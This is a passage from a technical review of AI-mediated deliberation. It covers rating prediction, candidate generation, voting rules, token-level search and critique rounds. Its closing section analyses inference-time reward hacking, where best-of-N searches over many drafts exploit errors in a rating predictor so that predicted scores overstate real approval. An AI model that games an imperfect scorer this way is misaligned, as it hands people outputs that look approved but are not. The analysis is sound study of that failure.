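It is also unclear how much information about the individual helps. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed how 1,396 people had rated chatbot answers. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general added 1.11 points. The abortion study suggests the opposite. Perhaps people agree more about chatbot answers than about abortion, although more than half of the conversations were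 about values or controversial topics. The histories were also short, with a median of six conversations per person.

Fact-checking notes probably fall in between, since raters may agree about clarity and sources but disagree about politics. Running the Community Notes network without the two rater numbers would show how much they contribute, but De and colleagues do not report that test.

### Whose ratings are hardest to predict

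In the Community Notes design, a predictor has little data on people who have rated few notes. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which describes a dataset built from the system's public records, explains that the algorithm leaves out anyone with fewer than ten ratings. The network therefore has no estimate of that person's viewpoint or leniency to use. Regularization also makes committed partisans with just over the minimum number of ratings look like moderates.

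The way De and colleagues draw the jury adds to the problem. Every rating counts equally in training, so people who rate thousands of notes influence the network most. But De and colleagues select jurors from all raters with equal probability, so the jury contains many occasional raters, whose ratings the network probably predicts worst. They mention that the selection could instead favour raters who would be likely to rate the note in question.

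A predictor that works from written opinions can handle a newcomer, but its accuracy depends on how that person writes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay about the Habermas Machine, warns that language models may be less accurate for people who use non-standard English or another language, or who struggle to put their views into words. The training sample was entirely British and had too few people over 65. The machine did equally well on average with a demographically representative group, but predictions could have been much worse for a small subgroup without noticeably changing that result.

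He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate individual evaluators of AI responses and found that evaluators who diverged from the consensus were harder to imitate. This is a problem for a search meant to protect dissenters. A few bad predictions about them can have little effect on the group's average rating, but a search that maximises the lowest predicted rating may depend entirely on one such prediction.

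Recruiting more people, as Bakker and colleagues did for every session, may help more than collecting extra ratings from the same ones. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a bound on a personalised predictor's error that depends on both the number of raters and the number of examples. The training method also matters. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that training a separate model for each person was a strong baseline. Methods that pooled data across people did up to 6% better, and methods designed to learn quickly from a few examples adapted best to new users.

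New topics seem to be less of a problem, at least within one country's politics. Bakker and colleagues kept 302 questions from 14 topic areas out of training, and participants preferred the search's statements on these by about the same margin as on familiar topics. But this tested the whole method, so it doesn't show how well the predictor did on its own. For Community Notes, the split by date tests the network on new posts from the period just after its training data, which is weak evidence of how it would do on a later controversy that divides people in a new way.

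When the raters are present, they can help the program predict their responses. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes, or asking a follow-up question when a prediction is uncertain. There is a little evidence that asking more questions helps. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a guided conversation of about 18 minutes raised the accuracy of predicted moral judgements from 53% to 65%, though with only nine participants. A simulated jury can't be corrected this way, because the raters it models don't know they are being simulated.

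## Writing the pool of candidates

A program can only return a statement that is already in the pool, however well it predicts ratings. In the medical-debt example, only one volunteer note mentioned credit reports, and the prompt included an instruction not to add facts. If every prompt had left that note out, none of the 100 candidates could have included the sentence aimed at Biden's supporters.

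### What the model reads

De and colleagues give the model only notes that call the post misleading and have not yet received a verdict. All the candidates therefore correct the post, though they can differ in tone and coverage. The model also works from text alone. In the main experiment, 59% of the posts had images, which it could not process. It also had no access to the pages that the notes linked to, so it can repeat a volunteer's description of a source but cannot check it.

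The researchers also used the simulated jury to choose the prompt. They ran several templates on a sample of posts and kept the one whose best candidates had the highest average jury score and broke the fewest rules. This is a sensible way to tune a prompt, but any bias in the rating predictor then affects both the writing of candidates and the selection among them.

When Bakker and colleagues want a statement for the whole of a small group, they put every member's opinion into every prompt. They have good evidence for this from trials in which they silently left out one or two of a group's five opinions. The people left out agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by an average of 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, while ratings of writing quality barely differed. By contrast, a candidate based on volunteer notes may well be better without the sarcastic note that cites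 "Commonsense.com", so it makes sense for De and colleagues' program to try different subsets of notes.

### Making the drafts differ

A model that gets the same prompt 100 times will write many similar notes. De and colleagues vary which notes go into the prompt and in what order, which gives only 15 possible prompts for three notes, 64 for four and 325 for five. Bakker and colleagues change only the order, which gives 120 possible orders for five opinions, more than enough for 16 drafts. Shuffling also makes the pool depend less on whose opinion comes first.

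The rest of the variety comes from chance. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token at random according to a list of probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%, and the 0.95 used by De and colleagues barely changes them, giving 61%, 30% and 9%.

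Both teams also used *nucleus sampling* with a cut-off of 0.8, which means the program keeps only the most likely words, up to a combined probability of 80%. In the example it would never write the third word, and it always writes a word whose probability is above 80%. This keeps out odd words that could derail a sentence, but at these settings the cut-off limits variety far more than the temperature does. Raising the temperature slightly would add little variety to the pool, so most of the differences have to come from the prompt.

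Chooi and colleagues tried more forceful ways of varying the prompt. In one version, they gave the model only the topic and asked for five statements at a time, each with a stated probability below 10%. This technique, *verbalized sampling*, is meant to draw out answers that the model would rarely give by default. For their main experiments, they instead had the model write as each invented voter, prompting it to reflect that person's values while trying to bridge different views. They chose this method partly because the resulting pools showed clearer differences between voting rules. These differences suggest a wider range of statements but don't measure it directly.

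Near-duplicate drafts waste computation. If 100 drafts contain only ten different notes, each in ten nearly identical wordings, the program predicts ratings for 100 texts to compare ten notes. Duplicates could also let a note beat a slightly better one just because the model wrote it more often. De and colleagues draw new random ratings for each candidate, so with a jury of 100, the highest-scoring of ten copies will typically score about 0.06 too high.

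Designers also have to decide whether to include candidates that lean to one side. Most of these won't be selected in a search for common ground, so they use up places in the pool. However, the model may misjudge what a neutral compromise would be for a particular group, and if every draft aims for that compromise, no rating predictor can correct the mistake by choosing among them.

### Training the writer on quality

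Bakker and colleagues preserved this range of positions when they trained the model that writes the candidates. They first prompted Chinchilla with a few sentences resembling a citizens' jury report, and later added three worked examples taken from statements that participants had already rated. Participants rated the new statements for quality and agreement, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7. They then repeated the process with statements from the fine-tuned model.

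The researchers ignored the agreement ratings at this stage so that the later selection would have different positions to choose from. But the quality ratings probably still reflected agreement to some extent, since the researchers note that people may use "quality" as a stand-in for it. If participants gave higher quality ratings to statements they agreed with, then selecting for quality also taught the model to write statements people would agree with. The researchers did not measure how varied the positions were before and after training, so it is hard to tell how much of that variety remained.

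Sixteen drafts is also a practical limit, because participants had to wait while the model wrote them. The wait was between 20 seconds and two minutes, depending on the experiment. Fact-checking notes can be written without participants waiting, so a pool of 100 is easier to manage.

### Filters

De and colleagues apply several rules to every candidate, and the rule against bad links rejected the most, 8% of those written by GPT-4o-mini. Most of these links were valid ones that the model had cut short, and a few were made up. The rate for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was 22%, so in a pool of 100, switching to GPT-4o-mini kept about 14 more candidates per post.

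The checks for argumentative or unclear writing each rejected less than 2% of notes. The researchers attribute this to the prompt, which already asks for neutral language. Another explanation is that GPT-4o-mini checked its own notes, answering yes or no to whether each one met the standard, and a model is likely to approve wording it has just chosen as neutral. The researchers give no rejection rate for the 280-character limit.

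These filters can run before or after the jury without changing the winner, because the jury scores each candidate separately. Filtering first only reduces the number of predictions needed. With a ranked vote such as the Borda count, the timing of the filters can change the winner, because removing one candidate can change how the others compare.

A search for widely approved statements may also need to filter out those that take no position. In early tests for Fish and colleagues' abortion study, GPT-4o sometimes gave noncommittal answers such as "Abortion is a sensitive and controversial topic that evokes strong emotions". They added a check for such statements, but it flagged nothing in the study itself, perhaps because they asked for a first-person opinion in the final prompt.

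### Writing for clusters of like-minded people

A prompt can hold five short opinions but becomes unwieldy with hundreds of long ones. Fish and colleagues dealt with this problem in their work on *generative social choice*, which combines voting theory with language models that can write new options. Unlike the other searches, theirs was for five statements that would together represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20 of them, so the statements could contradict each other.

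Their standard of fairness is *balanced justified representation*. If 20 people would all rate some possible statement at "excellently" or better as a summary of their views, at least one of them must end up with a statement that he or she rates that highly. The same must hold for every group of 20 and every level of the scale.

The procedure has five rounds. In the first, the search looks for the statement whose 20th-best predicted rating among all 100 people is highest, assigns it to the 20 who like it most, and sets those people aside. The second round does the same with the remaining 80, and so on. In the last round only 20 people are left, so the 20th-best rating is also the lowest, and the search has to find a statement that suits everyone not assigned in earlier rounds.

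At first the researchers asked GPT-4o to do a whole round in one go. It wrote good statements for a given group but was bad at working out which people could agree. They therefore gave the grouping to a clustering program:

1. GPT-4o summarises each person's answers as a list of points.
2. The program picks 50 of these points at random, and GPT-4o rates how well each point fits each person. Every person then has 50 numbers, which work like coordinates.
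3. The program divides the people into clusters of 20. It also forms two groups of ten and two groups of five, each around a randomly chosen person, because smaller groups tend to produce more specific statements.
4. For each group, GPT-4o lists the shared themes and the disagreements, decides which points to include, and writes a statement.
5. The rating predictor scores all the statements, along with unused ones from earlier rounds, and the program keeps the best.

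The first round produces nine new statements, and the whole procedure produces up to 35. Trying several groups guards against an unlucky cluster, but the researchers judged that gain with the same predictor that made the selection.

They then showed the five statements to 100 new people and matched 20 people to each. Of these, 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's answers in a single prompt and asked for five statements, and 78 people felt that way about their statement from this set. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 5.31 for the full procedure and 5.15 for the single prompt, so the clustering and scoring helped only a little. The largest group with a complaint under the fairness standard had five members for the full procedure and nine for the single prompt, well short of the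 20 needed for a violation. The researchers could only test each set against the statements in the other, so this result is encouraging but does not prove that either set is fair.

People's average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74. A statement that describes one cluster's view very well often describes other people's views badly, so most of these statements would make poor common ground. They could still be useful in a pool, as candidates that favor positions the model would not generate on its own.

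Writing for small groups has a theoretical weakness. Fish and colleagues prove that with 100 people and five statements, a writer that never sees more than 16 people at once cannot guarantee fair representation, however many times it tries. In the worst case, every small group has a favorite statement that nobody else likes, and the writer produces these instead of statements with broader support. Real opinions are probably more orderly, in which case random samples of people are enough, and the sample size does not have to grow with the population.

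*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. With 80 people and 160 words, it takes ten people to claim a 20-word statement. The method needs only some text from each person, such as a drug review or a suggestion for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. On the Bowling Green data, its statements received an average rating of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a single prompt containing everyone's comments and 2.79 for clustering people and writing one statement per cluster without scoring any alternatives. The method also came first on three sets of drug reviews. These results suggest that clustering helps little unless the program also scores the statements it writes, but GPT-4o supplied all of the ratings, not the people who wrote the texts.

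Including more source text in the prompt did not always help. On the reviews of an obesity drug, a single prompt that named only the topic averaged 3.15, compared with 2.75 for one that included all 80 reviews.

### How many drafts a guarantee needs

Chooi and colleagues use the proportional veto core, the set of statements that no group is large enough to block, to judge whether 16 statements are enough to find common ground. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the model's output to that statement. A tolerance ε raises the required share. At ε = 0.1, a group with 30% of the voters must prefer more than 80% of the output, instead of more than 70%. A statement is acceptable at that tolerance if no group can block it.

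At least a share ε of the model's output is acceptable in this sense. If each of the n voters in turn deletes the part of the remaining output that they like least, amounting to (1 − ε)/n of the original output, a share ε remains. These deletions remove anything a group could block, for much the same reason as in the deletion procedure described earlier.

With ε = 0.1, each draft therefore has at least a 10% chance of being acceptable, and the chance that m independent drafts all fail is at most 0.9^m. For a failure rate δ, it is enough to write

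m = ln(1/δ) / ε

drafts. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, so m is 3.0 / 0.1, or about 30.

Knowing that the pool contains an acceptable statement is not the same as knowing which one it is. To identify one, the researchers' algorithm writes τ statements and runs the earlier deletion procedure on them with randomly chosen voters. Their guarantee requires

τ = (8/ε²) × ln[(32/(ε²δ)) × ln(32/(ε²δ))]

With the same ε and δ, 32/(ε²δ) is 64,000, and its natural logarithm is 11.07. Multiplying the two gives about 708,000, which has a natural logarithm of 13.47. Multiplying that logarithm by 800 gives roughly 10,800 statements. Halving the tolerance ε to 0.05 doubles the first number to 60 but raises the second from 10,800 to about 48,000.

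A simple case shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a model writes only two statements, A and B, and half of the voters prefer each. If the model writes A slightly more than 60% of the time, A's supporters can block B at ε = 0.1, because half of the voters need more than 60% of the output to block a statement, but B's supporters cannot block A. If the model writes B slightly more than 60% of the time, B is the acceptable statement instead. A handful of drafts will almost certainly include both statements, but the program has to estimate how often the model writes each to find out which is acceptable. The number of samples this takes grows with 1/ε², as does the number needed to estimate how many voters prefer each statement.

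In this example, counting about 65 drafts, rather than 10,800, would give the right answer 95% of the time. The larger number comes from a guarantee that covers every possible set of voters and statements, and the constants in its formula are larger than necessary. Even at ε = 1, where every statement is acceptable, the formula still gives 67.

By the first formula, a pool of 16 contains a statement that is acceptable at ε = 0.1 at least 81% of the time. Raising that probability to 95% would require loosening the tolerance ε to about 0.17. The second formula gives no guarantee for a pool of this size, and the counting method in the example would choose the wrong statement about one time in five. Reaching the full guarantee for a group of five would require predicting about 54,000 ratings instead of 80.

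Small pools do much better than this in practice, at least with simulated voters. When Chooi and colleagues ran their veto rule on 20 statements and 20 voters, the winner's critical epsilon was below 0.01 in 95% of the abortion trials and at least 92% of the trials on every other topic. The task was often easy and far from the theory's worst case, since even a random statement on abortion met that standard 58% of the time.

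Very large pools can also make the predictor less reliable. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini, at low reasoning effort, to score 100 statements in one prompt, its rankings almost exactly reversed the order in which the statements appeared. They got usable rankings by having it repeatedly pick the top ten and bottom ten of the remaining statements.

The theory also complicates the advice to make a pool as varied as possible. Under the veto rule, ten similar statements are evidence that the model often writes that kind of statement, and how often it does so determines how much a group must agree on to block something. Deleting near-duplicates or asking for unusual answers changes each kind's share of the pool, and therefore who can block what. Randomly shuffling the opinions in the prompt is safer because every draft still comes from the same process.

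### When the group differs from the public

The all-conservative electorate mentioned earlier comes from a test in which Chooi and colleagues repeated their experiment with only progressive voters and with only conservative ones. They sorted their 815 invented adults by keywords in each description, which gave 431 progressives and 255 conservatives. The table shows the mean critical epsilon on abortion, where lower is better. The baseline in the last row is a random statement written from the viewpoint of someone outside the 100 voters.

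| Source of the statement | Mixed voters | Progressives | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule over 20 sampled statements | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 |
| Model, topic only | 0.0103 | 0.0185 | 0.2775 |
| Model, with 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0095 | 0.2313 |
| Model, with statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0055 | 0.1980 |
| Model, with descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 0.1065 |
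| Random statement from outside | 0.0700 | 0.2205 | 0.1360 |

The topic-only model scored 0.28 with conservatives, the same score it would get if every voter preferred the same 28% of the pool to its statement. That is 15 times further from acceptable than its score with progressives, so the compromise on abortion it writes by default is evidently much closer to the progressive position. Three of the four model versions did worse with conservatives than the random statement did.

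Showing the model 20 statements from conservative voters barely helped. It still wrote something near its usual compromise, even though its prompt contained the material for a better answer. The veto rule did well partly because it could only choose from statements written from the voters' own viewpoints. The vote was still needed to find the statements that suited the group, since a random pick from a one-sided pool like this scored 0.1751 on average.

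The problem was much smaller on the other five topics, which included healthcare, policing and the Electoral College. On those, the model's statements for conservatives scored between 0.0010 and 0.0088 when it was given descriptions of the voters. GPT-5-mini also played the voters in this experiment, and it may play conservatives as more uniform or less willing to compromise than real ones are. The keywords for "conservative" included "libertarian", which covers many people who support legal abortion.

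When a group may be one-sided, it helps to write some of the candidates from the members' own viewpoints. Where a neutral writer is enough, the researchers suggest using a base model, one not yet trained to be an assistant, because such models seem more politically moderate.

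## Searching within a sentence and revising after criticism

Best-of-N selection accepts or rejects whole statements, so it can't join the opening of one draft to the ending of another. Blair and Larson instead compare alternative wordings while the model is still writing a sentence. Best-of-N selection also uses only what people wrote at the start. The Habermas Machine collects people's criticisms of the winning statement and then generates a new pool of candidate statements.

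### Scoring unfinished sentences

Blair and Larson give each person a stand-in, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B whose prompt contains the question, that person's opinion and an instruction to consider only that opinion. As in their paraphrase test, the probabilities that this model gives to successive tokens serve as a measure of approval. Another copy, with everyone's opinions in its prompt, proposes a few plausible tokens, which keeps the text readable. The score of a partial statement a₁, …, a_t is

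min over i of [log pᵢ(a₁) + log pᵢ(a₂ | a₁) + … + log pᵢ(a_t | a₁, …, a_t₋₁)]

where pᵢ stands for the probabilities from person i's stand-in. This is the minimum rule again, applied to unfinished text.

*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial statements, four in the main experiment. At each step it extends all of them with the proposed tokens, scores the results and keeps the best four. *Finite lookahead* keeps only one partial statement. Before adding a token, it tries every continuation up to a set depth, then adds only the first token of the best one and repeats. With two choices per token and a depth of four, it compares 16 continuations each time. After either search, a language model tidies the ending.

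The method works only if an opinion changes the probabilities of the words that matter and leaves the others mostly unchanged. Blair and Larson checked this with pairs of nearly identical sentences. When the prompt described someone who favours stricter gun control, the probabilities shifted most where one sentence had "less" strict and the other "more" (2.09 standard deviations above the sentence's average). Telling the model that it was morning had a larger effect on "spaghetti" versus "pancakes" (4.26 standard deviations). These results are encouraging, but there were only four examples, and only one involved a political opinion.

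### Why a greedy search hedges

A greedy search always adds the token with the best immediate score. Suppose two people are discussing whether it is okay to eat animals. One has no objection, and the other objects to cruel farming. After "Eating animals is", the model proposes "acceptable" and "complicated". The first person's stand-in gives "acceptable" 50% and "complicated" 20%, and the second person's gives them 10% and 20%. Each token's score is the lower of its two figures, which is 10% for "acceptable" and 20% for "complicated", so the greedy search adds "complicated".

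Looking one token further reverses the choice. Suppose "if" could follow "acceptable" to start a condition about animal welfare, with a probability of 40% from the first person's stand-in and 90% from the second's. The probabilities of "acceptable if" are then 20% and 9%. If "and" follows "complicated" with a probability of 30% for both, "complicated and" gets only 6% from each. The search now selects "acceptable if", because its lower probability, 9%, is still more than 6%. Any word that takes a position is unlikely for at least one person, so a greedy search rejects it before reaching the qualification that would make it acceptable.

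This comparison works only if the continuations are the same length or their scores are averaged per token. The published pseudocode for lookahead also allows shorter continuations. Following it literally would lead back to the greedy choice, because "complicated" alone, at 20%, scores higher than every two-token continuation.

Four tokens is also a short distance to look ahead, since a useful qualification may take ten words. On the question "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?", lookahead produced a statement of about 150 words, which concluded that the state of democracy was "complex and multifaceted". Beam search can keep a bolder opening for longer, but only while that opening stays among the four best candidates.

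### A low score for a statement that two people contradict

Blair and Larson score finished statements by *egalitarian perplexity*. Person i's perplexity is exp(−s), where s is the same per-token average as in the paraphrase score, computed with person i's stand-in. The statement's score is the highest perplexity in the group, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the probabilities the stand-in gave the tokens have a geometric mean of one in four.

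They ran each method three times on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. Beam search averaged 2.87, lookahead 4.18 and best-of-four selection 6.35. A version of the Habermas Machine built by prompting Llama averaged 9.67, and the original machine's statements averaged 15.69.

Beam search and best-of-four both select for low perplexity, so the gap between them shows that beam search is better at achieving it. But the Habermas Machine selects by simulated vote, not for low perplexity. Blair and Larson acknowledge that its original statements are at a further disadvantage because a different model wrote them. Llama probably assigns lower perplexity to its own phrasing, whatever the statement says.

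None of this shows that people would agree more with the resulting statements, and the golden-age question gives a reason to doubt that they would. Two of the five participants had answered yes. Beam search produced a statement that included "We are not living in a golden age of democracy" and added that democracy was under threat and that everyone should uphold its principles. Best-of-four produced a more balanced statement, which credited Western countries with relatively high levels of freedom and called for more accountable government. Yet beam search had the better average score on this question, 3.22 against 8.57 for best-of-four.

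Averaging over tokens helps to explain this. Suppose a statement is 45 tokens long, and the stand-in for someone who answered yes gives "not" a probability of 1% where a more predictable word would get 50%. The word "not" makes the statement 50 times less likely but raises its perplexity by only 9%. A statement can therefore contradict someone's view and still score well if the rest of its wording is predictable.

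### What other models made of the results

Blair and Larson also ran a test that depended less on the model guiding the search. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, wrote a statement on each of five questions, three times with each of six methods. GPT-4.1 then used each participant's opinion to rank the six methods' statements from that person's point of view. The first column of figures gives the worst of these ranks for each method's statement, averaged over the 15 runs. The other two give egalitarian perplexity, scored first by Gemma and then by Llama, which had played no part in the search. Lower is better in all three columns.

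| Method | Worst rank (GPT-4.1) | Perplexity (Gemma) | Perplexity (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 3.33 | 7.43 | 7.58 |
| Best of 10 | 4.33 | 9.03 | 7.67 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 5.07 | 7.84 | 10.16 |
| Best of 5 | 5.33 | 9.75 | 7.67 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 5.40 | 17.11 | 12.48 |
| Lookahead, depth 3 | 5.80 | 8.01 | 8.49 |

Beam search beat best-of-five and best-of-ten when Gemma did the scoring but lost to both when Llama did, so much of its advantage seems to come from fitting the text to one model. GPT-4.1 rated it slightly above best-of-five, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. Lookahead came last, and at least one person usually ranked its statement lowest of the six. Widening the beam didn't help. A width of eight raised Gemma's perplexity to 12.56, which Blair and Larson attribute to discarding partial statements too early.

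GPT-4.1's rankings don't measure human approval, and model judges can disagree sharply. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) had two small models stand in for people and judge the same statements. Some statements came from a prompt that asked for specifics, and the others came from a plainer prompt. One judge preferred the specific statements 26% of the time and the other 87%.

Beam search looks better in the comparison when computation is taken into account. With five people, each partial statement needs six sets of next-token probabilities, one from each person's stand-in and one from the model that proposes tokens. A beam of four therefore needs 24 sets for each token of text. Writing four complete drafts and scoring them for five people takes about the same amount of computation, though it is easier to run in parallel. Best-of-50 takes about twelve times as much. A lookahead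 of depth four with two choices per token has to evaluate 15 partial statements before each token, which requires 90 sets of probabilities unless it reuses earlier results.

Token-level search also can't easily use a predictor trained on people's ratings, like the Habermas Machine's, because that kind of predictor is trained to score finished statements. Blair and Larson used next-token probabilities partly because it is hard to train a model to estimate how good an unfinished text will turn out to be. But these probabilities are a weaker signal, since they matched people's actual ratings only loosely in the abortion data.

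### A fair lottery

Blair and Larson prove a fairness guarantee for a random draw between statements, but not for beam search or lookahead. For the draw, they treat the probability that a person's stand-in assigns to a complete statement as that person's utility, and set each statement's odds to maximise the product of everyone's expected utilities. The resulting lottery is in the *ex-ante core*, which means no group could take its proportional share of the probability, assign it to statements of its own choosing, and leave at least one member better off and none worse off.

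Suppose two people each accept only their own statement. The lottery gives each statement a 50% chance. If it always chose the first person's statement, the second person could do better by moving half of the probability to their own. The draw is fair beforehand, but one of the two will reject whichever statement is drawn, so the lottery doesn't find common ground.

The exact method is also impractical for ordinary sentences, because two choices at each of 50 tokens already give more than a quadrillion possible statements. Blair and Larson's test used 81 artificial statements. Handling tokens in blocks makes the problem smaller, but they prove that this can remove the statements everyone values most, with no limit on how much value is lost.

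### Asking people what is wrong

Searching through wordings gathers no new information about people's views. This was true even of the prompted Habermas Machine in Blair and Larson's comparison, because a language model wrote the critiques from the participants' original opinions. Its poor score is therefore weak evidence about revision with real critics, who can raise objections that nobody had mentioned.

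In the real procedure, participants rank the first set of statements, read the winning statement and privately write a short critique of it. The Habermas Machine then writes new candidates from the opinions, the winner and the critiques. Its rating predictor also uses the critiques, so both the writing and the selection of statements improve if people explain themselves better the second time. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

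Tessler and colleagues ran this process with three sets of participants, 1,692 people in all. Participants preferred the revised winner 68%, 64% and 66% of the time, and the preference remained after the researchers allowed for differences in length. But participants saw the revised statement later and had put work into it, and people often value a result more when they have worked for it.

The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had been given the critiques. The time and effort were the same for both kinds of statement, and participants still ranked the ones based on their critiques higher. The estimated effect was 0.34, with a standard error of 0.12, after controlling for length. If this is on the log-odds scale, as in the paper's similar comparisons,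 the revised statements would be preferred in about 58% of direct comparisons, with a plausible range of 53% to 64%. Effort or order may account for part of the original 64–68%, but the designs differ too much to estimate that part by subtracting one figure from the other.

This is much better evidence than the perplexity scores, because the people whose opinions went into the statements also judged them. However, the version without critiques seems to have written new statements from the opinions alone, so the revised statements may have gained something from starting with a draft that had already won a vote.

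Revision doesn't always change much. *Habermas Machine* reproduces a session on compulsory voting in which the first winning statement included an idea that no participant had raised, encouraging turnout without coercion. The revised statements differed only in minor details. One participant stopped taking part and still disagreed with the majority at the end. The session compared several ways of writing statements, and the revised winner came from the fine-tuned model without a simulated election, so in this one case the critique round did as well without the search.

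The experiments stopped after one round of critiques. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that the process could continue for more rounds, but the 64–68% figure doesn't show whether a second would help. The first round may already resolve the easiest objections.

### What each method asks of people

Beam search needs only the participants' original opinions, which took five minutes to write in the Habermas Machine experiments. The full procedure with ranking and critiques took about 15 minutes per participant for each question, or 75 minutes in total for a group of five. That is little time compared with a meeting about a contested decision, but it may be more than people will give to a routine question, especially if they aren't paid, as the participants in these experiments were.

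Low and colleagues argue that faster AI mediators don't reduce this burden, because people still have to read, write and come back. On their public website, Habermolt, an AI agent interviews each user, then gives opinions and ranks statements on that person's behalf. Users can correct the agent at any time, and a weekly email shows them something it has done. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and correcting an agent is different from criticising a group's statement. Still, designers of a public version of the Habermas Machine shouldn't assume that everyone will return for the critique round, because if only the keenest people do, the revised statement will mostly reflect their objections.

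Fact-checking has the same problem on a larger scale. A simulated jury can rate any number of drafts but can't identify a missing fact, so X's Collaborative Notes rely on real contributors for feedback.

For large groups, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes working in layers, though this has not been tested. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check each step, and nobody would have to read a thousand opinions. But residents who criticised only their own table's statement would have no say in the two later rounds of compromise, and asking for critiques at every level would triple the number of rounds.

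## How many candidates to search before the prediction fails

A program with a rating predictor can search 16 candidates or 1,600. The larger pool will usually produce a higher predicted score, but how much people's actual ratings improve depends on the predictor's errors.

### Why the winner's score is too high

If two drafts are equally good, but the predictor scores one slightly too high and the other slightly too low, the search chooses the first. A pool of 100 drafts contains many such errors, so the winner's predicted score is too high on average, even if the errors cancel out across the pool. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

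To see how large the effect can be, suppose the candidates' true approval is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. Predicted scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's predicted approval is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the mean. True approval and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that lead on average, and the winner's true approval is only 1.25 above the mean. The table gives the same calculation for other pool sizes, in standard deviations of true approval above the average candidate.

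| Candidates | Predicted approval of the winner | Real approval of the winner | Real approval with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Real approval keeps rising here with more candidates, but more and more slowly. Going from 16 to 100 candidates adds 0.52, and the next 900 add another 0.52. A perfect predictor would reach the same real approval with 16 candidates as this one does with 100.

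*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the average overstatement:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the predicted scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected highest of N standard normal draws. For 100 candidates in the example, the expected real lead is 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.51 = 1.77. The share h² depends on the pool of drafts as well as the predictor. If the drafts were more alike, so that the standard deviation of true approval were half as large, and the prediction errors stayed the same, h² would fall from 50% to 20%. The best of 100 would then have an expected predicted lead of 2.80 but a real lead of only 0.56.

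### When more candidates make the result worse

Real approval never falls in this example because large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose that true approval lies between 0 and 1 and a draft gets a predicted score of 20. It is either an excellent draft with an error of 19 or a terrible one with an error of 20. Under a standard normal distribution, the smaller error is about 300 million times more likely, so the score is strong evidence that the draft is excellent. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often, the smaller error is only 1.2 times more likely, so the score is almost no evidence of the draft's quality.

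Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove what this means for very large pools when true quality is bounded:

- With independent normal errors, the winner's quality keeps rising towards the best possible.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off.
- With heavier tails still, such as Student's t, it eventually returns to that of an average draft.
- If the errors are normal but larger for bad drafts than for good ones, it can end up below that of a randomly chosen draft.

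A single feature that the predictor wrongly rewards can also reverse the gains from searching more candidates. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a long list of links, and the predictor always scores these highest although people rate them one standard deviation below the mean. The predictor is perfect on the other 98%. Four candidates are unlikely to include a bad draft, and the winner's real approval is on average 0.87 standard deviations above the mean. This average peaks at about 1.07 with ten candidates. With 100, the pool contains at least one bad draft 87% of the time, and the winner's average approval drops to −0.53, well below that of a random draft.

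Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this kind of flaw because they average over all the drafts. The highest-scoring draft in a pool of 16 has a 15% chance of being in the top 1% of all possible drafts by predicted score, but in a pool of 100 the chance is 63%. A predictor can therefore do well in a test with small pools and fail in larger ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average and well calibrated, yet the option it scores highest has a real value of zero.

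### The curve from 2022

Researchers often measure how hard a search selects by how far its winners differ from ordinary drafts. If u is the percentile of a draft's predicted score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, ordinary drafts are spread evenly over u, while winners have density N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

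log N − (N − 1)/N

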